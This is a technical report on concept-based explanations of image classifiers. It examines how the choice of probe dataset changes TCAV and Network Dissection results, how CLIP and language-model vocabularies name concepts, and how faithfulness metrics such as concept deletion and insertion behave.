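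Ramaswamy and colleagues' two lists for "bedroom" came from these datasets and a single ResNet-18 scene classifier. The comparison tests whether explanations carry over from object images to scene images while the classifier stays fixed. The two datasets disagreed under all three methods. For the sparse linear fit, these were the concepts with the largest weights:

| Scene class | ADE20K | Pascal |
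|---|---|---|
| hockey arena | grandstand, goal, ice rink, scoreboard | plaything, road |
| corn field | field, plant, sky, streetlight | tyre, sky, dog, water, signboard |
| tree farm | tree, hedge, land, path, pole | tree, tent, sheep, mountain, rock |
| hardware store | shelf, merchandise, pallet, videos, box | rope, shelves, box, bottle, pole |

Some of the disagreement is only in wording, such as "shelf" and "shelves". Missing labels may account for more of it, but they don't explain why "grandstand" is absent from the Pascal explanation of the hockey arena, since the label is in Pascal and appears in its explanation of a car showroom.

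#### Units with two names

Ramaswamy and colleagues compared the labels Network Dissection gave to 123 units that matched some concept in both ADE20K and Pascal. In the main paper they count 60 units with very different labels. In the supplement they count 69 and list them all, so 69 is probably the right figure. One unit is labelled a "pool table" detector using ADE20K and a "horse" detector using Pascal.

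A unit might get two names because it responds to two things. Ramaswamy and colleagues tested this by scoring each of the 69 units on both labels in both datasets. Only 7 units passed the 0.04 minimum for both, so they ruled this explanation out. But a low score may only reflect a difference in label names. In 30 of the 69 cases, the Pascal label is bus, train, aeroplane, motorbike, potted plant or TV monitor, and that label always scores 0.0 on ADE20K. This is probably because ADE20K has other names for these things. Its labels include "autobus", "railroad train", "plane" and "plant", so a unit that responds to buses in both datasets would fail the test.

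Naming differences don't explain everything, however. One unit has an IoU of 0.279 with "bus" on Pascal, which is high for this method. On ADE20K its best match is "tent", at 0.042, so "autobus" must have scored even lower. This may be because buses cover a smaller share of the pixels in ADE20K. Suppose the threshold leaves each unit active on 0.5% of all pixels, and a unit's strongest activations are always on buses. If buses cover 0.5% of the pixels, the IoU is 1. If they cover 0.01%, the unit must also be active on many other pixels, and its IoU is at most 0.01/0.5 = 0.02. That is below the minimum for labelling it "bus", although the unit hasn't changed.

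#### Concept vectors that point in different directions

The results for TCAV look the most damaging. Ramaswamy and colleagues trained vectors for 32 concepts, once on each dataset, and measured the cosine between the two vectors for each concept. A cosine of 1 means the same direction and 0 means perpendicular. The 32 cosines in the supplement have a mean of 0.087 and a median of 0.078, which probably explains why the paper gives the average as 0.087 in a table but 0.078 in the text. The highest cosine is 0.267, for "ceiling", while "wall" has 0.027 and "sofa" has −0.009. Two random directions among the 512 activations of this layer would typically have a cosine within about 0.04 of zero, so many of the pairs are hardly more alike than chance.

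Yet the vectors detect their concepts well. The usual measure is the AUC, the probability that a random image with the concept scores higher than a random image without it. The mean AUC was 92% for the ADE20K vectors and 88% for the Pascal vectors, each tested on its own dataset.

Two perpendicular vectors can both be good detectors of the same concept if the activations are correlated. Suppose a₁ and a₂ both rise whenever a sofa is present. Then (1, 0) and (0, 1) detect sofas equally well, and a low cosine between them doesn't necessarily mean that they respond to different things. But TCAV takes the dot product of the vector and the class weights. If the "living room" weights for these two activations are 2 and −1, the first vector gives a sensitivity of +2 and the second gives −1. The TCAV score for the same concept, class and classifier is then 1 with the first vector and 0 with the second.

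It is hard to say how much of the difference is due to the change of dataset, because Ramaswamy and colleagues give no baseline for it. Two vectors trained on separate halves of ADE20K might also have a low cosine similarity. In *On the Variability of Concept Activation Vectors*, Wenkmann and Garreau (2025) found that the variance of a concept vector falls roughly as 1/N, where N is the number of random images used as counterexamples, so quadrupling N roughly halves the typical error. Using more random images would therefore reduce the disagreement between halves of one dataset, but it would not remove the differences between Pascal and ADE20K.

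#### How different the datasets are

Ramaswamy and colleagues suspect that these discrepancies come from differences between the two image collections. A concept's base rate is the share of images that contain it. "Dog" has a base rate of 12.0% in Pascal and 0.5% in ADE20K, which may be why it appears in the Pascal-based explanation of a corn field. The base rates for "chair" are much closer, at 13.5% and 16.7%, but its two vectors still have a cosine of only 0.034, so differences in base rates alone don't explain the low cosines.

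Ramaswamy and colleagues also tested how well each probe dataset stands in for the classifier's own training images. They discarded the final linear layer of the scene classifier and trained a new one on the probe images to reproduce the original predictions. The new layer agreed with the old one on 75.7% of images for ADE20K and 63.7% for Pascal. Agreement was 89.3% for a bird classifier when the probe images came from its own dataset. They treat these figures as upper limits on what a concept-based explanation can capture, since the new layer uses all the activations while an explanation uses only the labels.

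The original layer would score 100% on this test, so the shortfall must come from the probe images. Some of the gap between 75.7% and 63.7% could reflect the number of images rather than their content. If 60% of the images were used for training, as in the other experiments, ADE20K supplied about 32 images per scene class and Pascal about 17. A comparison with equal numbers of images would be more informative.

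### How a base rate changes a weight

A change in base rate can alter a fitted weight even if the classifier and the labels are perfect. Suppose the presence of a dog adds exactly 2 points to the logit for "corn field", and nothing else affects it. We fit a single weight β for "dog" with an L1 penalty:

minimise ½ · (mean squared error) + λ|β|

If the base rate is *p*, the labels have a variance of p(1 − p), and the solution is

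β = 2 − λ / (p(1 − p)), or 0 if this is negative

With λ = 0.02 and Pascal's base rate of 12.0%, the variance is 0.106 and the weight is 2 − 0.19 = 1.81. With ADE20K's base rate of 0.5%, the variance is 0.005 and the formula gives 2 − 4.02, which is negative, so the weight is set to 0. The Pascal explanation therefore includes "dog" and the ADE20K explanation leaves it out, although a dog has the same effect on the classifier in both. A rare concept improves the fit on too few images to offset the penalty on its weight.

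One remedy is to rescale the labels so that every concept has the same variance. In this example, the two weights become 1.94 and 1.72 when converted back to the original units, so most of the difference disappears. Removing the penalty would eliminate the difference, but the explanation would then contain hundreds of concepts.

Other differences remain even with no penalty and unlimited images. Suppose the bedroom logit is 2 points higher if the image contains a bed, a pillow or both, and that beds and pillows occur independently. A bed then changes the logit only when there is no pillow. If a fraction *q* of the images contain pillows, the linear weight for "bed" is 2(1 − *q*), which is 1.8 when 10% of the images have pillows and 0.8 when 60% do. Each weight is the correct average for its own set of images, so improving the fitting method should not make them agree.

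The lost dog is an artefact of estimation that a better method could correct. The weight of the bed changes because the classifier's response can't be written as one fixed sum of concepts, so the user has to decide which images the explanation should cover.

### Is the disagreement mostly noise?

Piratla and colleagues argue that much of the disagreement comes from noise that existing methods ignore. Nobody can estimate a concept's importance from a probe dataset that lacks it, and a concept's measured strength is unreliable if the concept is hard to recognise. They illustrate the problem with a small network that separates red and green images from blue and white ones. When they removed red images from the probe dataset, most methods gave "red" the wrong importance.

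Their method, U-ACE (Uncertainty-Aware Concept Explanations), estimates the error in each concept's strength and gives less weight to concepts with large errors. It needs no human labels. Instead it uses CLIP, a model that represents images and phrases in the same space, so a user can specify a concept by typing its name. The strength *m* of a concept in an image, and its error *s*, are

m = cos θ · cos α and s = sin θ · sin α

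θ is the angle between CLIP's vectors for the image and the phrase. The angle α measures how badly a linear function of the classifier's activations reproduces CLIP's scores for the concept over the probe dataset. If the fit is perfect, α and the error are both zero. If the activations contain no information about the concept, α is close to 90 degrees, so the strength falls towards zero and the error is large.

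U-ACE then fits weights that predict the logits from the strengths, with a heavier penalty on concepts with larger errors. In a simplified case that Piratla and colleagues analyse, the weight of a concept is

weight = (u · w) / (u · u + λσ²)

where *w* is the vector that determines the logit, *u* is the concept's average vector and σ² is the variance of the noise. If u · w, u · u and λ are all 1, a concept without noise gets a weight of 1 and a concept with σ² = 4 gets 0.2.

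#### The test on 50 scenes

Piratla and colleagues repeated the comparison of ADE20K and Pascal on a ResNet-18 classifier trained on Places365. They chose 50 scene classes with at least 20 images in each dataset. They also dropped about 300 scene labels from the vocabulary, leaving 730 concepts, because naming a scene does not help explain why an image was classified as a scene. To compare methods whose importance scores have different scales, they replaced each score with the concept's rank divided by the number of concepts.

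Their reference, which they call the Oracle, is a sparse linear fit to human labels, much like that of Ramaswamy and colleagues. O-CBM and Y-CBM are adaptations of two concept bottleneck methods that also use CLIP but don't model uncertainty. Lower numbers are better throughout:

| Method | Change between ADE20K and Pascal | Distance from Oracle, ADE20K | Distance from Oracle, Pascal |
|---|---|---|---|
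| Oracle | 0.41 | – | – |
| TCAV | 0.41 | 0.13 | 0.41 |
| O-CBM | 0.32 | 0.19 | 0.20 |
| Y-CBM | 0.33 | 0.16 | 0.18 |
| U-ACE | 0.19 | 0.09 | 0.11 |

U-ACE roughly halves the change, from 0.41 to 0.19. O-CBM and Y-CBM already reduce it to about 0.33 without modelling uncertainty. CLIP scores the same 730 phrases in both datasets, which removes mismatches such as "bus" and "autobus", and it gives graded scores instead of yes-or-no labels. Only the further drop to 0.19 could be due to modelling uncertainty.

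The remaining difference of 0.19 is still large, equal to about 140 places in a list of 730 concepts. It could come from noise that U-ACE misses or from real differences between the images, as in the example of the bed and the pillow. Piratla and colleagues name both causes but don't separate them. Comparing U-ACE's results on two random halves of ADE20K would help to separate them, since any disagreement between the halves would be noise.

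Stability alone is also a poor target. A method that ranked the concepts alphabetically would give the same list for both datasets and explain nothing. Piratla and colleagues' results show a milder version of this problem. With a weaker penalty, O-CBM's change between datasets fell to 0.12, below U-ACE's, but its distance from the Oracle rose to 0.29 on ADE20K and 0.35 on Pascal. With a stronger penalty, the distances were 0.12 and 0.11, nearly as good as U-ACE's, but the change rose to 0.46.

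The Oracle is also an awkward standard. It changes by 0.41 between the two datasets, so a method that matched it perfectly on both would change just as much. U-ACE can do well on both measures partly because the distance uses only the Oracle's top 20 concepts, while the change uses every concept with a non-zero importance. The Oracle's weights are only correlations, so agreeing with it doesn't show that a method is faithful.

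The figures may understate TCAV's performance, because Piratla and colleagues took every method's activations from the last layer before the logits, where a single concept vector can score only 0 or 1. Many concepts would then tie, and the researchers broke ties alphabetically. TCAV's top concepts for "tree farm" on ADE20K included a pane of glass and a helicopter. On a dataset of birds in which each image has detailed labels, TCAV shared an average of 1.68 of the Oracle's top ten concepts, compared with 1.34 for U-ACE.

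### What later studies add

No paper from 2025 or 2026 appears to directly replicate the ADE20K and Pascal comparison, but several recent papers are relevant to the reasons for the disagreement.

Yan, Oikarinen and Weng (2025), in *Faithful and Stable Neuron Explanations for Trustworthy Mechanistic Interpretability*, work out how far a score measured on a probe dataset can be from its true value. For the AUC, the error is at most

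r = √( ln(2/δ) / (2ρ(1 − ρ)n) )

with probability 1 − δ, where *n* is the number of probe images and ρ is the base rate. For "dog" at 95% confidence, this gives 0.14 on ADE20K and 0.04 on Pascal, although ADE20K has twice as many images. What counts for a rare concept is the number of images that contain it, and ADE20K has only about 100 with dogs. If the user compares all 1,200 or so Broden concepts at once, the limits widen to 0.23 and 0.07.

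The formula assumes that the probe images are a random sample from the images of interest. It accounts for sampling variation within ADE20K or within Pascal, but not for the difference between either dataset and Places365. A small *r* on Pascal is therefore no evidence that the result holds for the scene classifier's usual images.

High accuracy doesn't guarantee that a separator has learned the right concept either. Lysnæs-Larsen, Eggen and Strümke (2025), in *Probing the Probes*, tested this on 148 object concepts from Broden with an ImageNet network. They trained an ordinary separator for each concept and collected images that it wrongly flagged. They then trained a second separator to recognise these false alarms, using no images of the concept. On new images, the ordinary separators detected the concept with 81% accuracy and the ones trained on false alarms with 74%, where chance is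 50%. The mean cosine between the two separators' vectors was 0.62, compared with 0.44 between the vectors for "sink" and "toilet".

Much of what a separator learns is therefore context that tends to accompany the concept. This could be a serious problem for scenes. In ADE20K, most beds are presumably in bedrooms, so a "bed" vector may partly respond to the curtains, the lamps or the room. An explanation that attributes the bedroom logit to "bed" would then be close to circular. In Pascal, the same vector may respond to sleeping cats. The AUCs of about 90% that Ramaswamy and colleagues report are compatible with either possibility.

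### Choosing and reporting a probe dataset

Ramaswamy and colleagues recommend a probe dataset that resembles the classifier's training images. For a Places365 classifier, ADE20K is better than Pascal by this criterion, and labelling a random sample of Places365 images would be better still. If the classifier will run on other images, such as photographs from a particular estate agent, the sample should come from those, because the weights depend on the images they are averaged over.

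Each concept also needs to appear in enough images. By Yan and colleagues' formula, a rare concept must appear in about 740 images to keep the error in its AUC below 0.05. This is a worst-case figure, so fewer images are often enough, but a concept with 20 examples shouldn't appear in an explanation without a warning. If a concept is absent from the probe dataset, its importance is unknown, not zero. Ramaswamy and colleagues would also drop concepts that are harder to learn than the class they explain.

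Merging synonyms before any comparison prevents disagreements that are only about wording. Guan and colleagues use ConceptNet, a database of everyday concepts and their relations, to merge pairs such as "armchair" and "chair". This loses some detail, since an armchair may be better evidence for a living room than a chair is.

For TCAV, the user should check where in the image a concept vector responds. Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues recommend comparing this area with the labelled region and testing the vector on images in which the usual context is misleading. For a "bed" vector, these images could show bedrooms photographed from an angle that hides the bed, and beds in a shop.

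A report of the results should name the probe dataset and give its size, the base rate of each concept, the vocabulary after merging and the strength of any penalty. It should also include a measure of stability. Yan and colleagues repeat the labelling on resampled versions of the probe dataset and return a set of candidate concepts for each unit instead of a single name. Resampling captures only the noise within one dataset, so users should also try a second probe dataset if one exists. If the results differ, they can report the shared concepts, such as "bed" for bedrooms, as more reliable and the others as specific to the probe images that produced them.

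## Naming discovered concepts with a language model

Running CRAFT or FACE on all of Places365 leaves 9,125 unnamed concepts to label by hand. A ready-made vocabulary would save this work, but it has to suit the classes. *A Concept-Aware Explainability Method for Convolutional Neural Networks* (Gurkan, Arica and Yarman Vural, 2025) used the same 200 objects from Broden to explain ImageNet and Places365 networks. The method returned oven, kitchen island and exhaust hood for a photograph of a kitchen, but for an alligator lizard it returned objects that are often white, because the vocabulary has no word for reptiles. Only 580 of the 1,000 ImageNet classes match or relate to any of the 200 concepts.

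Language-Anchored Decomposition (LAD), which Akash and colleagues published in July 2026, uses a language model to write a new vocabulary for each class. It then finds a concept vector for each name in the vocabulary.

### Writing the vocabulary

The language model, gpt-4o-mini, receives a class name and instructions to list exactly 25 visual concepts of two or three words each, covering parts, textures, shapes, contexts and actions. The instructions exclude the class name, its synonyms and vague words such as "object" and "scene". For "cat", the answers might include "pointy ears" and "green eyes".

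A word filter then removes repeats, phrases with vague words and phrases that share a word with the class name. It spares phrases that contain a word from a protected list of colours, parts, materials, environments and similar attributes. Next, LAD uses CLIP to compare each phrase with the average of up to 100 images of the class. Starting from the best match, LAD keeps a phrase only if its cosine similarity with every phrase already on the list is below 0.80. If fewer than 25 phrases remain, LAD queries the language model again. After ten rounds it drops the CLIP filter, so a difficult class may end up with phrases that the filter would have removed.

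In *Label-Free Concept Bottleneck Models*, Oikarinen, Nguyen and colleagues (2023) had already used similar prompts and filters to build a new classifier rather than to explain an existing one. When they generated their ImageNet vocabulary a second time, the classifier's accuracy hardly changed (71.89% against 71.95%), but the explanations of individual images could look quite different. An explanation therefore depends partly on a single run of the language model. *Multimodal Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) describes generating the vocabulary five times and measuring how closely the lists agree in meaning, a check that would also suit LAD.

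### From CLIP scores to concept vectors

To locate a concept, LAD draws a thin red circle around one cell of a grid, usually seven by seven, and compares the marked image with the phrase. The score of concept *k* at cell *p* is

S_pk = cos( CLIP(image with a circle at *p*), CLIP("a photo of" + concept *k*) )

Shtedritski, Rupprecht and Vedaldi (2023), in *What does CLIP know about a red circle?*, found that drawing a red circle around part of an image directs CLIP to that part without hiding the rest. When they matched the names of bird parts to points in photographs, 58% of the matches were correct with circles, compared with 26% with crops. Circles should help with scenes, since a circled patch of floor still looks like part of a room. But the rest of a bedroom can also raise the score for "soft pillows" in a cell that contains only floor.

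Ordinary NMF searches for both the strengths *S* and the concept vectors *V*. LAD uses the CLIP scores as *S* and solves only for *V*:

minimise ½‖A − SV‖² over V, with every entry of V at least zero

Here *A* has one row for each cell of each training image. With *S* fixed, the problem is convex, so unlike NMF it has no inferior local optima. LAD also resolves the kind of ambiguity in the earlier bedroom table, where "bed" and "floor" fitted no better than "bed" and "bed with floor", because the pair it finds depends on CLIP's scores.

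To explain a new image with activations *A′*, LAD keeps the concept vectors and solves for the strengths, as CRAFT does, by non-negative least squares:

minimise ½‖A′ − S′V‖² over S′, with every entry of S′ at least zero

CLIP plays no part in this step. The strengths in the explanation come from the classifier's own activations.

#### A small case

Here are invented numbers for two cells of a bedroom photograph, with two activations and two concepts:

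| Cell | a₁ | a₂ | CLIP score, "soft pillows" | CLIP score, "wooden floor" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| bed | 2.6 | 0 | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| floor | 0 | 5.2 | 0.2 | 0.3 |

An exact fit would need negative entries in the concept vectors. Under the rule against them, the best "soft pillows" vector has a zero for a₂ and the best "wooden floor" vector has a zero for a₁. The other two entries are

(0.3 × 2.6) / (0.3² + 0.2²) = 6 and (0.3 × 5.2) / (0.3² + 0.2²) = 12

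so the vectors are (6, 0) and (0, 12). Now suppose a cell in a new image has the activations (3, 3), perhaps because the bed meets the floor there. Since 0.5 × (6, 0) + 0.25 × (0, 12) = (3, 3), the strengths are 0.5 for "soft pillows" and 0.25 for "wooden floor".

LAD also reports each concept's contribution to the reconstruction:

contribution of concept *k* = ‖s_k‖ · ‖v_k‖ / (sum of the same product over all concepts)

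where s_k lists the concept's strengths over the cells of the image. In the new cell, both products are 3, so each concept contributes 50%. But if the "bedroom" class weights are 1 for a₁ and 0 for a₂, the pillows raise the logit and the floor has no effect on it. The formula leaves out the class weights, so it cannot show this difference.

The CLIP scores in this example are close together, as real ones tend to be. Oikarinen and colleagues kept a Places365 concept if its five highest scores averaged at least 0.28, so even a good match may not score far above that. A high baseline in the scores makes the fit worse. In the example, the scores and vectors reproduce the bed cell as (1.8, 2.4) instead of (2.6, 0). Subtracting 0.2 from every score first would make the fit exact.

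Other methods correct for the baseline. *Interpreting CLIP with Sparse Linear Concept Embeddings (SpLiCE)* (2024) subtracts averages because CLIP places images and phrases in different regions of its space. *Show and Tell* (Benou and Riklin Raviv, 2025) centres each concept's scores and cubes them to emphasise strong matches. Akash and colleagues do not describe such a correction. Solving for the strengths again on a new image repairs much of the damage to the reconstruction, but the scores still give LAD only a faint signal about which name belongs to which part of the image.

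### Object words and scene words

The prompt template refers to "the ImageNet class" and suits objects better than places. The table compares concepts that Akash and colleagues report for the electric guitar with an invented list for a kitchen:

| Kind of concept | Electric guitar | Kitchen |
|---|---|---|
| part or object | tuning pegs, fret markers | gas stove, hanging pots |
| material | maple neck, metal strings | tiled backsplash, steel sink |
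| setting | stage lighting | window over sink |
| people | musician posture | person chopping vegetables |

"Stage lighting" is context for a guitar, because a guitar is the same object in a shop. If the concept turns out to be important, the classifier may be relying on the surroundings. This reasoning doesn't work for a scene class like kitchen, because the window and the cook are part of what a kitchen looks like and the class can't be separated from its background.

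Object vocabularies already contain many context words. LAD's concepts include "crowd in the background" and "court floor line" for basketball, and "urban street setting" and "paramedics nearby" for ambulance. The church vocabulary has both "brick exterior" and "interior chandeliers", which are unlikely to appear in the same photograph. Scene classes probably often need to cover such different views, which leaves fewer of the 25 vocabulary entries for each view.

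#### Objects that many rooms share

Like CRAFT and FACE, LAD does not link concepts across classes, so "wooden cabinets" could appear for both kitchens and offices with separate vectors. The near-duplicate filter works only within a class, and CLIP's ranking places phrases that are typical of a class above those that distinguish it. "Wooden cabinets" will rank high for kitchens if most kitchens have them, even if most offices do too.

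A single vocabulary for all classes lets readers see which concepts the classes share. In the model that Oikarinen and colleagues trained on Places365, "a high elevation" counts towards both "mountain" and "mountain snowy". Snow and ice concepts count towards "mountain snowy", while "lava" and "crater" count towards "mountain".

A scene vocabulary isn't necessarily short even when classes share concepts. Using that procedure, Benou and Riklin Raviv obtained 2,544 concepts for the 365 scene classes in Places365 and 4,741 for the 1,000 ImageNet classes, or about seven per scene class and five per object class. These counts include overlapping phrases, such as "a toilet" and "a room containing a toilet" in Places365. The filter also removes phrases close to any class name, which eliminates more object words from the ImageNet vocabulary than from the Places365 one.

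#### Concepts that restate the scene

Without filters, the three largest weights for "automobile" in Oikarinen and colleagues' model were for "cars", "car" and "a car". A concept that merely restates the class can be harder to catch when the class is a scene. "Cosy sleeping area" shares no word with "bedroom" and avoids the vague words on LAD's list, so only the prompt's ban on synonyms could exclude it. CLIP is also likely to rank such a phrase above "brass lamp", because it describes the whole room and so matches the average bedroom image better.

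The protected list can also let class names through on scene datasets. It includes "forest" and "ocean", which are useful context for an owl or a ship but repeat the class name when the scene class is itself "forest" or "ocean". Even on ImageNet, the final ambulance vocabulary includes "ambulance text", although the prompt forbids the class name.

A concept that restates the scene could score very well in a deletion test. If the "cosy sleeping area" vector covers most of the image, removing it removes most of the information the head uses to recognise a bedroom. The explanation would score as faithful but be uninformative. For Places365, it would be sensible to drop the protection for environment words and compare each phrase with all 365 class names, as Oikarinen and colleagues do, before checking any faithfulness score.

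### Removing the language

Akash and colleagues tested how much the language contributes by replacing the CLIP scores with strengths that NMF learned from the same activations. On 500 ImageNet classes with a ResNet-34, accuracy stayed at 1.000, and concept insertion (C-Ins), which measures how quickly performance recovers as concepts are added back, fell only from 0.973 to 0.942. The deletion score (C-Del) fell much further, from 0.902 to 0.507. They conclude that the language changes which concept vectors the method finds and brings them closer to what the classifier uses.

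Accuracy here is the share of images whose top predicted class stays the same after reconstruction. It is probably weak evidence about the concepts, because all 25 vectors come from images of one class, so almost any mixture of them should resemble that class.

The fall in C-Del is large, but it doesn't show that the meaning of the words is responsible, because replacing the scores also replaces a convex problem with one that has many solutions. The result is much like ICE, which scored 0.545 on the same images. FACE also uses no language but scored 0.939, so language is one way to get a high C-Del but isn't necessary. There is some evidence that language makes the fit more stable. On MobileNetV3-Large, a small network, C-Del was 0.946 for LAD, 0.804 for CRAFT and 0.781 for FACE, and the scores of CRAFT and FACE varied widely between classes.

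A better control, which the ablation does not include, would keep the CLIP scores but use the wrong words, for example by explaining electric guitars with the kitchen vocabulary. If C-Del stayed near 0.9, the benefit would come from fixing the strengths to some smooth map of the image rather than from the names.

#### Vocabulary size

More concepts give better scores, at least on ImageNet:

| Concepts per class | C-Ins | C-Del | Mean squared error |
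|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.941 | 0.860 | 1.477 |
| 25 | 0.973 | 0.902 | 1.483 |
| 50 | 0.985 | 0.953 | 1.543 |
| 100 | 0.992 | 0.956 | 1.382 |

Most of the improvement in C-Del occurs by 50 concepts. Reconstruction error doesn't fall with it and is highest at 50, so the better scores can't simply reflect a closer reconstruction. If each larger vocabulary contained the smaller ones, the lowest possible fitting error could not rise. Either the vocabularies aren't nested in this way, or the reported error isn't the quantity that LAD minimises during fitting.

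A larger vocabulary may matter more for scenes, which contain more kinds of things. LAD has no leftover subspace like MCD's, so anything the vocabulary omits must go into the named concepts or the error. If the kitchen list lacks "refrigerator", the refrigerator's activations may be assigned to "steel sink", and the classifier's real cue would then appear under the wrong name.

Time is unlikely to limit the vocabulary much. LAD fits the vectors for a class in 0.03 seconds, compared with 2.6 seconds for FACE. Writing the vocabulary takes 15 seconds per class and computing the CLIP scores takes about 6, so a first run over Places365 would take a little over two hours at these speeds.

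### What a name proves

CLIP matches the phrase to the image, and it can make mistakes. Shtedritski and colleagues found that only large versions of CLIP responded reliably to red circles. With ViT-B/16, the version LAD uses, they matched 22% of bird-part names to the right point and 34% of those for other animals, where guessing would give about 8% and 13%. CLIP may do better in rooms, because pillows and floors are larger and further apart than a bird's beak and throat. But circling something can also change which words CLIP matches to it. With the same version, circling people raised the share matched to words such as "criminal" and "thief" from 24% to 56%.

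Akash and colleagues answer that the classifier, not CLIP, determines which named concepts have influence. A concept whose CLIP scores don't fit the classifier's activations should get a short vector and therefore have little influence. As evidence, they compare the concept scores for 50 images before and after optimisation. The initial CLIP scores are fairly uniform, while the optimised scores are more spread out, and they attribute this difference to the classifier's internal features.

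The bedroom example shows why this spread is weak evidence. Solving for the strengths of its two cells changes them from CLIP's (0.3, 0.2) and (0.2, 0.3) to (0.43, 0) and (0, 0.43). If CLIP had confused the phrases, giving "soft pillows" the higher score on the floor and "wooden floor" the higher score on the bed, LAD would attach (0, 12) to "soft pillows" and (6, 0) to "wooden floor". The strengths would spread out just as much, and the reconstruction, accuracy, C-Ins and C-Del would be identical, because none of these measures depends on whether the names are right.

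The classifier filters out some bad names, because a phrase whose CLIP scores are unrelated to any activation over thousands of cells tends to get a short vector. But it can't separate "soft pillows" from "padded headboard" if CLIP scores both highest at the head of the bed, and rooms contain many such pairs.

A language model may give different names to things that the classifier does not distinguish. Gurkan and colleagues listed the 30 filters that respond most strongly to each concept and measured how much these lists overlap. In a ResNet-18 trained on Places365, "windowpane" and "blind" shared 93% of their filters. An explanation that names "window blinds" would probably be too specific for that network, even if blinds are in the picture.

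LAD's names seem to stay attached to the same kind of region, which counts in its favour. Akash and colleagues show "maple neck" on the neck of the guitar in several photographs, while FACE's leading unnamed concept moves from one part to another. This supports "neck" but not "maple", which would need to be tested on guitars with necks of other woods.

The supplement reports cases in which the names fail. On photographs of skin lesions, "fluid filled" and "thin membrane" marked the rim of a vascular lesion instead of its interior. C-Del was 0.418, compared with 0.954 on photographs of the retina. Akash and colleagues list this as a limitation and advise reading the maps as showing where the evidence lies, not as complete medical reasoning. With a vision transformer, a type of network that mixes information from the whole image at every layer, "large ears" covered an elephant's whole head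 and "cold blooded" marked the rocks and water around a crocodile. The vocabulary filters had also failed, since cold blood isn't visible in a photograph. Accuracy and C-Ins were both 0.98. C-Del was 0.02, but this score isn't comparable with the others because the transformer's classification head uses a summary of the image that the deletion doesn't change.

Checking the names requires evidence from outside CLIP. As with TCAV, one can compare the map for "wooden floor" with labelled floors. Another test is to replace the wooden floor in a photograph with carpet and measure whether the concept's strength falls. If it stays the same, "floor" is a safer name than "wooden floor".

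## Measuring faithfulness

A concept can have the right name and still contribute little to the classifier's output. Researchers test how much concepts contribute by rebuilding the output from them, removing them to see what changes, or checking whether they contain enough information to predict the output. These tests can disagree sharply. In one benchmark, CRAFT's explanations gave the same top class as the classifier for 90.6% of images, but their probabilities were about as far from the classifier's as those of random explanations.

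### Rebuilding the output

The simplest measure replaces the activations with their reconstruction, the weighted sum of concept vectors, and runs the classifier head on it. It then counts how often the top class stays the same:

agreement = (images with the same top class before and after) / (all images)

The ICE paper uses this measure and the relative error in the logit of the labelled class, |y − ŷ| / |y|, where *y* is the original logit and *ŷ* is the logit after reconstruction.

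Relative error and agreement can both mislead. Take the bedroom image with logits of 9 for "bedroom" and 8 for "living room". If the reconstruction lowers the bedroom logit to 7.9 and leaves the other at 8, the relative error is only 12%, but the top class changes. If it lowers every logit by 2, the relative error is 22%, but all the probabilities stay the same. Agreement measures only whether the top class stays the same. For the "English springer" class (a dog breed), Bhusal and colleagues found that CRAFT and ICE kept the right answer after reconstruction but had a high KL divergence, so the other probabilities had shifted.

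FACE adds to its objective the KL divergence between the original probabilities *p* and the rebuilt ones *q*, which is the sum over classes of pᵢ · ln(pᵢ/qᵢ). This can penalize an overconfident reconstruction more than an underconfident one. If the classifier gives "bedroom" 99% and "kitchen" 1%, and the reconstruction gives each 50%, the KL is 0.64. Swapping the two distributions raises it to 1.61, although the same amount of probability has moved. A scene classifier often splits its probability between several rooms, so overconfident reconstructions may raise the KL more for it than for an object classifier.

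Kumar and Ahuja accept KL for comparing methods but object that it gives no absolute measure of faithfulness. A reader can't tell from a KL of 0.3 how much of the output the explanation got wrong.

None of these measures uses the importance scores. A method that found good concept vectors but ranked them backwards would have the same agreement and KL as one that found the same vectors and ranked them correctly.

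### Removing and restoring concepts

Concept deletion (C-Del) tests the ranking. The user sets the strength of the most important concept to zero everywhere in the image, then does the same for the second, and so on, recording the accuracy each time. Bhusal and colleagues define the score as

C-Del = [(A₀ − A₁) + (A₀ − A₂) + … + (A₀ − Aᵣ)] / (r + 1)

where Aₖ is the accuracy after deleting the top *k* of *r* concepts. Concept insertion (C-Ins) starts with every strength at zero, restores the concepts in order of importance and takes the area under the accuracy curve, divided by *r*. Higher is better for both.

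C-Del scores for explanations of different lengths are not directly comparable, because the formula divides by r + 1, which limits the score to 0.96 with 25 concepts and 0.83 with five. The formula also starts from A₀, the accuracy after reconstruction, so CRAFT's 40% accuracy on reconstructed "train" images would limit its C-Del for that class to 0.38 even with a perfect ranking.

Accuracy here means agreement with the label. Bhusal and colleagues use only images that the classifier gets right, so the label always matches its original prediction. For a Places365 classifier that is often wrong, it would be better to count how often its original prediction stays the same.

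#### Opposite directions

Papers score deletion in opposite directions. *A Holistic Approach to Unifying Automatic Concept Extraction and Concept Importance Estimation* (Fel, Boutin and colleagues, 2023) uses the area under the curve, so a low score such as 0.2 is good. The same score is poor on the scale Bhusal and colleagues use, where higher is better.

Subtracting one score from 1 converts it to the other only if both curves show the same quantity on a scale from 0 to 1. Fel and colleagues record the network's output for the class, while Bhusal and colleagues record accuracy, so a reader can correct the direction but not the number. Other tests of the methods in this report differ even more:

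| Method | What the test removes | What it records |
|---|---|---|
| ACE | image regions, replaced with grey | accuracy |
| MCD | image regions, filled in by inpainting | accuracy |
| HU-MCD | image regions, masked as the network runs | accuracy |
| CRAFT | concept strengths, set to zero | logit of the class |
| FACE | concept strengths, set to zero | accuracy |

#### The same faithfulness, different scores

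C-Del also depends on how the evidence is distributed among the concepts. Suppose the classifier predicts a class whenever its logit exceeds a rival's, which is fixed at 3. An object image has three concepts that contribute 6, 1 and 1 to the logit, and a scene image has three that contribute 3, 2.5 and 2.5. Both sets add up to 8, and both explanations list the true contributions in the right order.

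| Concepts removed | Object logit | Object accuracy | Scene logit | Scene accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8 | 1 | 8 | 1 |
| 1 | 2 | 0 | 5 | 1 |
| 2 | 1 | 0 | 2.5 | 0 |
| 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The area over the accuracy curve, with straight lines joining the points, is 0.83 for the object and 0.50 for the scene (0.75 and 0.50 by Bhusal and colleagues' formula). The scene explanation scores lower only because no single concept decides the class. If the same total were spread evenly over 25 concepts, even an exact explanation would score 0.38.

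C-Ins has the same problem. Restoring the first object concept brings the logit to 6, which is enough for the class to be predicted, while restoring the first scene concept brings it only to 3, which is not enough. The areas under the curves are again 0.83 and 0.50. If the first scene concept contributed 3.1 instead of 3, the scene C-Ins would jump to 0.83 while the scene C-Del stayed at 0.50.

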